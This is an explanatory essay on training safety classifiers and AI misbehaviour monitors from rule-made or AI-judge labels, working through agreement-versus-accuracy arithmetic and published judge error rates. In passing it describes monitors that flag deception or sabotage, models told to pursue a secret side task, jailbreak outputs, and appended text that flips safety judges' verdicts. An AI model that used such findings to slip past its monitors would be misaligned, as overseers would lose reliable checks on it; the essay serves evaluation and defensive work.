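# Do safety classifiers trained on rule-made or AI-judge labels learn more than the labeller knew?

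## Where do the labels for safety classifiers come from?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that reads a prompt, a chatbot's response or a whole conversation and marks it as harmful or not. Companies put these classifiers around chatbots to block requests for help with things such as weapons or fraud. Developers also run them over web text to remove harmful pages before training a new language model on it. A misbehaviour monitor is similar, but it checks the AI system's own conduct for deception, sabotage, cheating or other behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read all of a tested model's reasoning and actions during a task and mark the points where the tested model broke the rules.

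Most safety classifiers learn from examples that a labeller (a person, a rule or another model) has marked as harmful or benign. Training on thousands or millions of these examples adjusts the classifier, known as the student, until its marks match the labeller's. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the student is not given the written policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the items marked unsafe have in common, so it is also trained on the labeller's mistakes. In much current work the labeller is a keyword rule or a language model, which raises the question of whether a student can become more accurate than its labeller, and how anyone would find out.

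### Why people label so little of the data

Human labelling is slow and may distress the people who do it. The project behind *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, used an average of twelve trained annotators over six months, and accepted only volunteers because of what they would have to read. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Almost a quarter (24.4%) scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress, and those who saw distressing content daily scored worse than those who saw it less often. A single survey can't establish that the exposure caused the distress, but the pattern is consistent with that explanation. People who test AI systems by provoking harmful output face similar exposure, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, and they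 also have to think up the provocations.

Annotation teams also read far more slowly than automated monitors. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents went through tens of millions of transcripts in five months. When policies change, a developer has to retrain the classifier, which used to mean collecting new examples first (Fortune, 2025).

Some systems skip the student and give the policy to a language model, which judges each item directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, as do most misbehaviour monitors, according to Martin and Roger (2026) in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*. But reasoning about every item takes time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better. A common compromise is to have a large model label a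 sample, then train a small student on those labels to handle the rest.

### One pipeline, step by step

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes HarmFormer, a filter for web pages, in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

The team collected three million pages, a million from each of three large web collections. They wrote a prompt, called TTP, for OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each page under five categories of harm. In each category, a page could be safe, "topical" (a neutral treatment of a harmful subject, such as a history of riots) or toxic. GPT-4o labelled all three million pages. Most were safe, so the team discarded many of the safe ones to balance the classes. They divided the rest into about 253,000 pages for training, 14,000 for tuning and 14,000 for testing. The student was a model of a type built for long texts, with 149 million parameters,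 far smaller than GPT-4o. They reported an F1 score (defined below) of 0.85 on the test pages.

Holding pages back like this guards against a student that has merely memorised its training data, but not against errors in the labels. GPT-4o marked the test pages in the same pass as the training pages, so the 0.85 measures how well HarmFormer reproduces GPT-4o's marks on new pages. Mendu and colleagues openly describe the test set as "annotated by TTP". When data is labelled before it is split, the held-out portion carries the same labeller's marks unless somebody labels it again.

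Researchers often don't test safety classifiers against human labels. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score web text from 0 to 5 for harm, set aside part of those scores "as ground truth labels", and compared classifiers by how well they matched those labels. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained small classifiers on noisy judge labels and leaves testing on human-curated data to future work. One exception is *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which built a moderation model of the same name and collected new human labels for its test set.

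### The kinds of label

The simplest labeller is a keyword rule, which marks a text as harmful if it contains a word on a list. Mendu and colleagues note that such a rule may flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the term "self-harm". Developers also use keyword rules to detect refusals, by searching a chatbot's response for phrases like "I can't help with". Another method is to label each item according to the dataset it came from. Every prompt in a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into dropping its safeguards) is labelled harmful, and every prompt in a collection of homework questions is labelled benign, without anyone reading them. Labels made by simple rules like these are called heuristic labels.

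When a language model writes the training items, the developer can also take each label from the instruction that produced the item. Martin and Roger told a model to write some conversations about hacking that a given policy should block and some that it should allow. A model may not write what it was told to, so they had a stronger model grade all 53,333 conversations against the policy, and the filtering that followed removed about one in eight. Instructions can also supply labels for misbehaviour. One of Martin and Roger's datasets holds reasoning traces from models answering a biology question. In some cases the model was also told to work secretly on a mathematics problem. The label records which instructions the model received.

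A judge label comes from a language model that reads the item along with a policy or rubric, as GPT-4o did for HarmFormer. Some teams combine the judgements of several models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a training set of 1.19 million samples that mixes human-annotated and synthetic data. Several versions of the company's own Qwen models voted on each unlabelled item, and the combined vote reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels. However, all the voters belonged to one model family, so they may well make the same mistakes. More elaborate schemes replace the plain vote with a label model, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each voter is and weights its votes accordingly. In the framework described in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022), a voter can be a keyword rule,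 an existing model or a crowd worker, and any of them may abstain.

Human labels usually come from a vote too. For WildGuard's test set, Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, took the majority answer, and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed.

One dataset can combine several of these kinds of label, and it is easy to lose track of where they came from. WildGuard's training set, which is separate from its test set, has 86,759 items, most of them synthetic. GPT-4 labelled the generated responses and their prompts, and the team moved items whose labels didn't match the intended ones. On a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's labels agreed with a human vote 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the prompts from real users. Only 9,491 items, about 11%, came from existing safety datasets that annotators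 had written. Yet *GLiGuard* (2026), which trained a later classifier on this set, describes the labels as "human-annotated". To find out what such a classifier learned from, readers have to check the paper that introduced the dataset.

### Scoring a classifier

The standard metrics are easiest to understand with a hypothetical example. In a set of 10,000 items, 100 are truly harmful, so the base rate is 1%. A keyword rule catches 60 of these and wrongly flags 200 benign items.

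| | Truly harmful | Truly benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the item | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Rule passes the item | 40 | 9,700 | 9,740 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all items the rule gets right, here 9,760 of 10,000, or 97.6%. A rule that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99%. Recall is the share of harmful items the rule catches, here 60%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 60 of 260, or 23%. F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, which gives a number nearer the lower of them, here 0.33. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items the rule wrongly flags, here 200 of 9,900, or 2.0%.

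A monitor with a 2% false-positive rate would raise about 200,000 false alarms over ten million innocent transcripts. Precision depends heavily on the mix of items. If the same rule, with the same recall and false-positive rate, ran on 10,000 items of which half were harmful, it would catch 3,000 harmful items and wrongly flag about 100 safe ones, so its precision would rise from 23% to 97%. This matters for test sets like HarmFormer's, from which the team had removed many of the safe pages. In the original web collections, GPT-4o marked only 2% to 4% of pages as toxic.

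Many classifiers output a score rather than a yes or no, and the developer picks the threshold above which an item counts as harmful. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The keyword rule has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. Its AUROC is 0.79, which is fairly good given that three-quarters of the items it flags are benign. Martin and Roger use AUROC by default, but for strong classifiers they use a version that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because low rates are what matter in deployment.

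Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The rule flags 2.6% of items and 1% are harmful, so if its flags were unrelated to harm, the rule's label would still match the true label on 96.45% of items, nearly always because both labels were "benign". Actual agreement is 97.6%. Kappa divides the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, (0.976 − 0.9645) / (1 − 0.9645), which gives 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between annotators. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation project, reports it between an item's final label and one annotator's label.

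### Which two sets of labels?

All of these metrics compare two sets of labels, and the arithmetic runs the same way whichever two go in. In the keyword example one of them was the truth. In a real project the truth is expensive, and the labeller's marks often stand in for it. An F1 score in a paper may therefore compare the student with its labeller, the labeller with the truth, or the student with the truth. Reports often merge these. Mendu and colleagues happen to give figures for all three, if human labels count as the truth:

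| Comparison | Items | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student against labeller | 14,000 web pages marked by GPT-4o | 0.85 |
| Labeller against truth | 491 web pages marked by two experts | 0.83 |
| Labeller against truth | 1,680 short texts from OpenAI's moderation test set | 0.80 |
| Student against truth | the same 1,680 short texts | 0.73 |

Some of HarmFormer's drop from 0.85 to 0.73 probably comes from the shift from the web pages it trained on to short texts, so the whole drop can't be attributed to GPT-4o's errors. HarmFormer's 0.73 was also lower than the 0.80 of its labeller, GPT-4o, and this comparison is fair because both scores come from the same items and the same human labels.

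Mendu and colleagues tested several other systems on the 491 pages that their experts had marked, but they report no score for HarmFormer there. That score would be the most useful number, because it would compare HarmFormer with expert labels on the kind of text it was built for. The 14,000-page test is no substitute, because its labels come from GPT-4o, which had trouble with pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it. Where GPT-4o wrongly marked such a page as toxic, the test counts a student model as correct if it repeats the mistake and as wrong if it lets the page through.

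## What does high agreement with the labeller prove by itself?

With only two labels, harmful and benign, we can work out by counting how far a student's agreement with its labeller can be from its true accuracy.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose the labeller is wrong on a share e of the items, the student differs from the labeller on a share d, and both happen on a share b. With only two possible labels, a student that differs from a wrong label must be right, so b is the share of items on which the student corrects the labeller.

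The student can go wrong in two ways. It can repeat a labeller error, which happens on a share e − b of the items, or it can depart from a correct label, which happens on a share d − b. Its true error is the sum:

(e − b) + (d − b) = e + d − 2b

A test against the labeller's marks reveals d but not e or b. Still, b can't be negative, so the student's error is at most e + d. And b can't be larger than e or d, so the error is at least the difference between them, |e − d|. (This assumes that e + d is at most 1. Beyond that, the two groups of items must overlap and the upper limit is lower.)

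Take 1,000 items on which the labeller makes 100 errors and the student differs from it 50 times. The student's errors depend on how many of the 50 disagreements are labeller errors:

| Disagreements where the labeller is wrong | Labeller errors the student repeats | Correct labels the student departs from | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

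All three students score 95% against the labeller's marks. Their true accuracy is 85%, 90% and 95%, and the labeller's is 90%.

If a student agrees with its labeller on every example, it makes exactly the same errors. So a student can only do better than its labeller by disagreeing with it. The most accuracy it can gain is the disagreement rate, when every disagreement corrects an error. A student with 99% agreement is therefore at most one percentage point more or less accurate than its labeller.

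This makes agreement a poor way to choose between students. A perfect copy of the labeller in the example would have 100% agreement and make 100 errors, while the student in the last row has 95% agreement and makes 50.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes this problem for medical tests. When a new test is compared with an older, imperfect one, agreement will be poor if the new test is better, but it could also be poor because the new test is worse. No statistical method can determine which is true from the comparison alone.

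Some theoretical results address when disagreement with the labeller is a good sign. For models that predict a number, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates a strong student's gain over a weak labeller to their "misfit", or how far apart their outputs are. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends this to classification, under conditions on the set of models from which training picks the student. Without conditions like these, large disagreement is equally compatible with the student having learned more than the labeller or less.

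### Who is right where they disagree?

The student makes fewer errors than the labeller when e + d − 2b is less than e, that is, when b is more than half of d. This condition doesn't depend on the labeller's overall error rate. In the example, the student does better if more than 25 of the 50 disagreements are labeller errors, whether the labeller made 100 errors in total or 400. To find out which is better, a developer needs true labels for the 50 disagreements but not for the other 950 items. More unlabelled text won't help, because the same text and marks are compatible with different true labels.

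In an invented example in the FDA guidance, a new test and an old test agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A reference test shows that the new test is right on eight of the other nine patients and the old test on one. Both tests are wrong on seven of the 211 patients where they agree. So the old test makes 8 + 7 = 15 errors and the new one makes 1 + 7 = 8, which matches the formula: 15 + 9 − 2 × 8 = 8.

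Someone who checked only the nine disagreements would know that the new test made seven fewer errors on these patients. They wouldn't know whether that meant 8 errors against 15 or 1 against 8, because they wouldn't see the errors both tests made. AI judges share errors too. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two language-model judges checked AI tutors for sycophancy, such as going along with a pupil's mistake. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520, which suggests that a flag from just one judge was usually right. They also reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges agreed, and found 10 in which both had missed sycophancy.

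The FDA advises against correcting the labels only on the disagreements and then recomputing the score on the whole set. In its example, the correction raises the new test's apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, while its true accuracy is 96.4%. The score can only rise, because the corrections can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. Even settling the disputes by coin flip would raise it. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, also reviewed labels selectively. Two people re-examined up to 100 items on which the dataset's label and two language models did not all agree, and their decisions became the reference labels. This kind of review can't find errors shared by the dataset and both models.

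Counting errors also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that in the 50 disagreements, the student corrects 30 of the labeller's false alarms but misses 20 harmful items that the labeller caught. The student makes 90 errors to the labeller's 100, but it lets through 20 more harmful items, so a developer might reasonably prefer the labeller. The same arithmetic works within the truly harmful items alone, so it helps to check who is right separately for harmful and benign items.

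### Assuming that the disagreements are independent

Another way to infer accuracy from agreement is to assume a value for b. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to decide whether a chatbot's answer to a question matches a reference answer. A larger language model, Nemotron-Super, labelled both the test examples and about a million training examples. Eleven people made 3,212 annotations, which matched Nemotron's labels 97.5% of the time.

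To estimate how the student would score on human labels, the team assumed that it is as likely to agree with Nemotron where Nemotron is wrong as where it is right. If A is the student's agreement with the labeller and ρ is the labeller's agreement with humans, the estimate is

Aρ + (1 − A)(1 − ρ)

The first term covers items where the student agrees with a correct label, and the second covers items where it disagrees with a wrong one. For the 1,000-item example, this gives 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Because the labeller is wrong on 10% of items, under the assumption 10% of the disagreements, 5 of the 50, fall on labeller errors. The student corrects those 5 but gets 45 correctly labelled items wrong, so it makes 140 errors in total.

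In the earlier notation, the assumption sets b equal to e × d. The student's error minus the labeller's is then d − 2ed, or d(1 − 2e). This is above zero whenever the student disagrees at all and the labeller is right more than half the time, so the best possible student under this assumption is a perfect copy of the labeller. The formula may be useful as a cautious estimate of accuracy, but it can't show whether a student has outdone its labeller, because it assumes that the student hasn't.

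The formula gives a very conservative estimate when the labeller is good. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the student agreed with Nemotron on 98.5% of answers, and Nemotron agreed with people on 96.4%. Those two figures alone allow a student accuracy anywhere from 94.9% to 97.9%. The formula gives 95.0%, almost the bottom of that range.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say the assumption fits what they observed, but their breakdown of the 80 cases where people and Nemotron disagreed gives some reason to doubt it. In a third of those cases the answer was ambiguous, and in another 22% it was long and contained several possible answers. Such cases are probably hard for the student too, so it would be surprising if it agreed with Nemotron on them as often as on easy ones.

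*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides a more direct check. Khan and Misri trained a student model with about 395 million parameters to answer set questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a support ticket. One language model wrote and labelled all the messages. A second, from a different family, also labelled the 1,065 test messages and disputed 37 of the original labels. The student disagreed with the original label on 39.9% of the disputed messages but only 12.2% of the others. If its disagreements were unrelated to labelling errors, the two rates should have been about the same.

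The second labeller is also a language model, so its disputes don't prove that the labels were wrong. But even if it was right about all 37, the student was still much less accurate than its labeller. The student disagreed with about 140 labels, and both language models accepted about 125 of those. The other 15 or so were disputed, so the student did disagree at a higher rate where the labels were doubtful.

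### When harm is rare

As the keyword example showed, two sets of labels agree on most items by chance when harmful items are rare. In the FDA's example, which compares a new test with an old one, 23% of the patients have the disease. With four times as many healthy patients, that share falls to 7%, and agreement between the tests rises from 95.9% to 97.5% although neither test has changed. But the new test then marks only 77% of the old test's positives as positive, down from 91%. The agency therefore recommends reporting agreement separately for positives and negatives.

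A small pilot shows how misleading overall agreement can be. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, gave 18 test prompts to three language models and labelled the 54 responses by hand. One of the models then judged all 54. The table compares its agreement with the hand labels to that of a constant answer, which gives every response the most common label.

| What the judge assessed | Judge's agreement | Constant answer's agreement | Cohen's kappa | Less common labels matched |
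|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 |
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 noncompliant |
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 |

On safety risk, the judge agreed with Reynolds 72% of the time, less often than if it had always answered "no risk". It did not correctly label any of the 11 responses that Reynolds had marked as risky. Without the comparison to a constant answer, 72% agreement might have seemed tolerable.

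The pilot is too small to show how good the judge is in general. The 95% interval for the safety-risk kappa runs from −0.09 to 0.33, and the refusal kappa of 0.79 is based on two refusals. One person wrote the prompts and supplied all the labels. But the judge had some advantages, because it could see the expected behaviour for each prompt and 18 of the responses it graded were its own.

Reynolds also tried two other judges. The best of them scored 77.8% on task success, compared with 66.7% for always giving the same answer, but it never used the label "partial success", which applied to 11 responses. A student trained on lopsided labels can also raise its agreement by never predicting the rare label that matters most.

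Kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement, but it can't detect shared mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic diagnose why school pupils had got mathematics questions wrong. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.76 to 0.78, but between each model and the agreed human labels it was only 0.52 to 0.60. The models tended to make the same mistake, diagnosing a conceptual gap too often. Some of the human labels could be wrong too, since the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.59 before they discussed their differences. The study also used only 100 items, chosen to include many hard ones. Even so, someone who saw only the agreement between models would have thought the diagnoses more reliable than the human labels suggest.

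### What agreement does show

High agreement on new items, well above what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer, shows that training worked and that the labels follow a pattern a model can learn from the text. Low agreement may come from a bug, too little data, or a labeller that applies its policy inconsistently.

The pattern may be simple. Khan and Misri also trained a much simpler classifier that uses only the words and short strings of characters in a message. It matched 85.9% of the labels, compared with 86.9% for the large model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

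Agreement can also show that a cheap model can replace an expensive one. The student in *BERT-as-a-Judge* has 210 million parameters and takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop chip. It matched Nemotron's labels on 98.6% of answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that was not in its training data. Agreement is the right measure for a developer who already trusts Nemotron's judgements and wants them at lower cost, but the result only holds for items similar to those tested. Khan and Misri warn that their scores probably overstate performance on real messages, because the same model generated the training and test items.

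If the labeller's error rate is known and small, a classifier's agreement with the labeller closely approximates its accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) shows that accuracy minus agreement equals the labeller's error rate minus twice the share of items that both get wrong. Since the shared errors can't outnumber the labeller's errors, accuracy and agreement differ by at most the labeller's error rate.

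On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, people agreed with 96.8% of Nemotron's labels, so its error rate e is about 3.2%. The student agreed with Nemotron on 88.2% of answers, so its accuracy is between 85% and 91.4%. A rule that searched for the answer by its format agreed on 67%, so its accuracy is between 63.8% and 70.2%. The ranges don't overlap, so the student is more accurate than the rule if the answers people checked were representative.

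Safety labels can be much less reliable. GPT-4's labels for WildGuard matched the human vote 95% of the time on the best task and 82% on the worst. If the human vote is correct, a classifier trained on these labels that agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of items could be 90% to 100% accurate on the best task, but only 77% to 87% accurate on the worst.

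## How often are rules and AI judges wrong, and does combining them help?

To estimate a student's accuracy from how often it agrees with the labeller, we need to know how often the labeller is wrong. Researchers measure this by having people label a sample of the same items. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the labeller's error rate ranged from about 5% to about 50%, depending heavily on which items people checked.

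The kind of error also matters, because a student can learn systematic errors, which recur on a recognisable kind of item. A keyword rule that flags every page containing "self-harm" makes errors of this kind. Random errors don't depend on what the item contains, as when a judge labels the same text differently on a second run.

### Rules and judges on ordinary content

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in 32 language models, compared three ways of detecting refusals against human consensus on 200 responses. One, a keyword rule that searched for 31 phrases such as "I cannot", was right on 77.5% of the responses. It raised only four false alarms but missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. A classifier trained on the rule's labels would therefore get many examples of indirect refusals marked as compliance.

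Language models did much better on the same responses. GPT-4o was right on 94% of them, and a smaller judge built for the task was right on 90%. The smaller judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.80, close to the 0.81 between annotators.

Judges do worse on harm than on refusal, which is a fairly clear concept. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examined whether models refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules. Two reviewers checked one judge's answers on 200 cases. The judge's kappa with the reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 on whether the model had helped, deflected or refused, but only 0.56 and 0.50 on whether the case involved harm. The judge labelled too many cases harmful, but its "no harm" verdicts always matched the reviewers' consensus.

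The same lean appears on a larger scale in a repeat of HateBench, a benchmark that tests hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, gave the benchmark's 7,838 human-labelled texts to GPT-5-mini with a judging prompt. It matched the human label on 6,772 of them, or 86.4%. The other 1,066 divide as follows:

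| Human label | Judge's label | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Not hate | Hate | 748 |
| Hate | Not hate | 270 |
| Hate | Not applicable | 29 |
| Not hate | Not applicable | 19 |

The judge labelled 449 more of the benchmark's texts as hateful than people did. Its errors also cluster. It disagreed with people on 28.9% of the texts written by OPT, an older model from Meta, but on only 6.2% of those by GPT-3.5. Its F1 was about 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.96 for texts about Christians. F1 depends on the share of texts about each group that are hateful, so differences in that share may explain some of the gap. Still, a student can easily detect which group a text mentions, and could learn to make errors about the same groups.

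Becker and colleagues then generated new texts with nine models and labelled 100 from each by hand. The judge matched 87.6% of these labels, and it again called harmless texts hateful more often (58 times) than it called hateful texts harmless (19 times). It made no errors on texts from two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, but those models had refused most of the requests and produced no hate speech, so their texts were easy to judge.

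Two-thirds of the generation attempts for HateBench wrapped the request in a jailbreak prompt, and the error counts don't separate the resulting outputs from the ordinary ones. Becker and colleagues note that the jailbroken models often swore without being hateful, which may account for some of the false alarms.

Some apparent judge errors are also ordinary disagreements about harm. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two language models and three people rate the same 80 examples. Kappa between a judge and a person was 0.71 for the tested models' reasoning and 0.74 for their final responses, at least as high as between two people. With only 80 examples, this is weak evidence that judges label as well as people, but it suggests that no labeller could have reached a kappa near 1.

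### Changes of style and wording

An error rate measured on one style of text may not hold for another. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels 99% to 100% of the time. The story versions had a large effect on some of the four safety judges:

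| Judge | Accuracy on the originals | Harmful originals missed (of 50) | Harmful stories missed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83% | 6 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 25 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 93% | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 2 | 1 |

Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter instead, with nine false alarms on the stories and six on the originals. Lists barely affected any judge. With 50 harmful items, a change of one or two could easily be chance, but the HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are hard to explain that way.

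Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, made a smaller change: they added a short fixed text before or after each of 600 replies, without editing the replies themselves. Additions that only changed the tone altered 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% of any other language-model judge's. Additions that also made a claim had larger effects on GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. The most effective one reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts.

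Zhou and colleagues also separated random from systematic error. When a judge read the same text three times, its verdicts differed on 0.3% to 4.8% of replies, depending on the judge. Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs removes much of this random error, but it lowered the 19.9% figure only to 18.2%. Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only the content lowered it to 1.7%.

A judge's consistency depends on the subject as well as the style. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same responses in English and five other languages. They had no human labels, so they measured only each judge's consistency, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. Gemini's safety verdicts had an alpha of 0.80 for requests about subjects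 such as violence and crime, but 0.46 for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. In the second category, another judge, Command-A, gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it called almost everything safe.

Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't be giving it. The other judges mostly disagreed. The disagreement is about policy, so reading the responses more carefully wouldn't settle it. A developer who uses Haiku to label data adopts Haiku's policy, perhaps without noticing.

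### Responses produced by attacks

Judges also label the output of jailbreaks, which may be garbled or stay on the subject without giving any real help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges do this. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests both plainly and through four attack methods, one of which makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request.

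That produced far too many responses for people to read, so a judge called StrongREJECT scored each one from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. They rated each from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice, as long as the model had tried to comply. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and hired labellers, who first had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled another 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-benign decisions.

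People checked 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged and rated 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, so nearly four out of five of these flags were false alarms. The paper's text transposes the percentages and gives 78% for harmful.

The researchers then tested Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier against the human labels. They used a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half benign for every combination of model and attack, so a judge that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Three of the judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

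A badly chosen threshold could produce scores like these, so the researchers also computed AUROC. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a better threshold wouldn't have helped much.

These figures cover only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, so they don't show how often the judges are wrong across everything an attack produces. Most of the responses it filtered out were probably plain refusals that any judge would get right, while the benign responses that remained were all ones it had wrongly flagged. Suppose the attacks had produced 100,000 responses, and a second judge correctly passed all 93,358 that StrongREJECT hadn't flagged but was wrong on half of the 6,642 it had. That judge would be 96.7% accurate overall but only 50% accurate in this study. The filter also removed any harmful responses that StrongREJECT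 missed, so the study can't show how often the other judges would have caught them.

The lower figure still matters for training, because the items a judge flags become the "harmful" examples a student learns from. If the labelled responses are typical of those StrongREJECT flagged, 78% of the "harmful" examples in a training set it labelled would be benign by human standards, however accurate its labels were overall.

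The four judges date from 2024, and newer models may do better. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "harmful", since a judge that checks for usable instructions will disagree with people who count a failed attempt as harmful.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a very different result for one of the same judges. Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses to attacks (kappa 0.90), while the human raters agreed with each other on 89.0%. The sample included clear cases, such as an attack under which the raters judged that an undefended model had complied in all 20 of its responses and a defended version in none of 18. A sample like that tests how well a judge separates obvious compliance from obvious refusal, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept mostly doubtful cases.

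Judges also don't always err in the same direction under attack. When WildGuard labelled jailbreak responses for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), it counted many refusals as compliance and made few errors the other way. But *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested safety judges on 35,508 responses to disguised Chinese requests, found that Llama Guard 4 caught only 43% of the unsafe responses. The reference labels in that study came from a process assisted by a language model, and experts audited only samples. Llama Guard 4's accuracy was 82%, but the published rates imply that about a fifth of the responses were unsafe, so answering "safe" every time would have scored about 80%.

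### When the same annotator labels twice

A judge's measured error rate may not hold for the next batch, because its labels can change even when the model stays the same. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a study of social-science labelling, found that a language model's annotations changed between prompts with the same meaning, and that a majority vote only partly reduced the variation.

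*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes a case where this seriously damaged a student model. The task was unrelated to safety. The student, a small model, had to extract facts about companies from text and mark each fact's status, such as observed, asserted, denied or planned. A language model had labelled the training passages. Al Ameen later extended the labelling guide to cover some new types of fact and had the same language model relabel the same passages.

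The additions to the guide covered only the new types, but the language model also began using the old statuses differently. The share of facts it marked "observed" rose from 28.5% to 51.9%. Al Ameen scored the students against a separate annotator, which marked 7.7% of facts "observed". A student trained on the earlier labels agreed with that annotator's statuses 80% of the time, while one trained on the new labels agreed 43% of the time.

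The separate annotator was also a language model, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.43 shows that the labelling convention changed, not necessarily that accuracy fell. But each student could still have matched its own training labels well, so a test on held-out labels from the same run would have missed the change. Al Ameen solved the problem by labelling the old types of fact under the old guide and the new types under the new guide, then merging the results. A developer who adds a category of harm to a safety policy and relabels everything runs the same risk.

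*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends recording the exact model version and relabelling a fixed set of audit items whenever the version changes. If kappa moves by more than 0.05, for example, the team should stop and investigate or relabel the whole dataset. The team should also repeat the audit after any change to the instructions, because in Al Ameen's case the guide had changed and the model hadn't.

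### How a label model weighs the votes

A majority vote among several unreliable judges might cancel out their mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right on 80%, the same as one judge.

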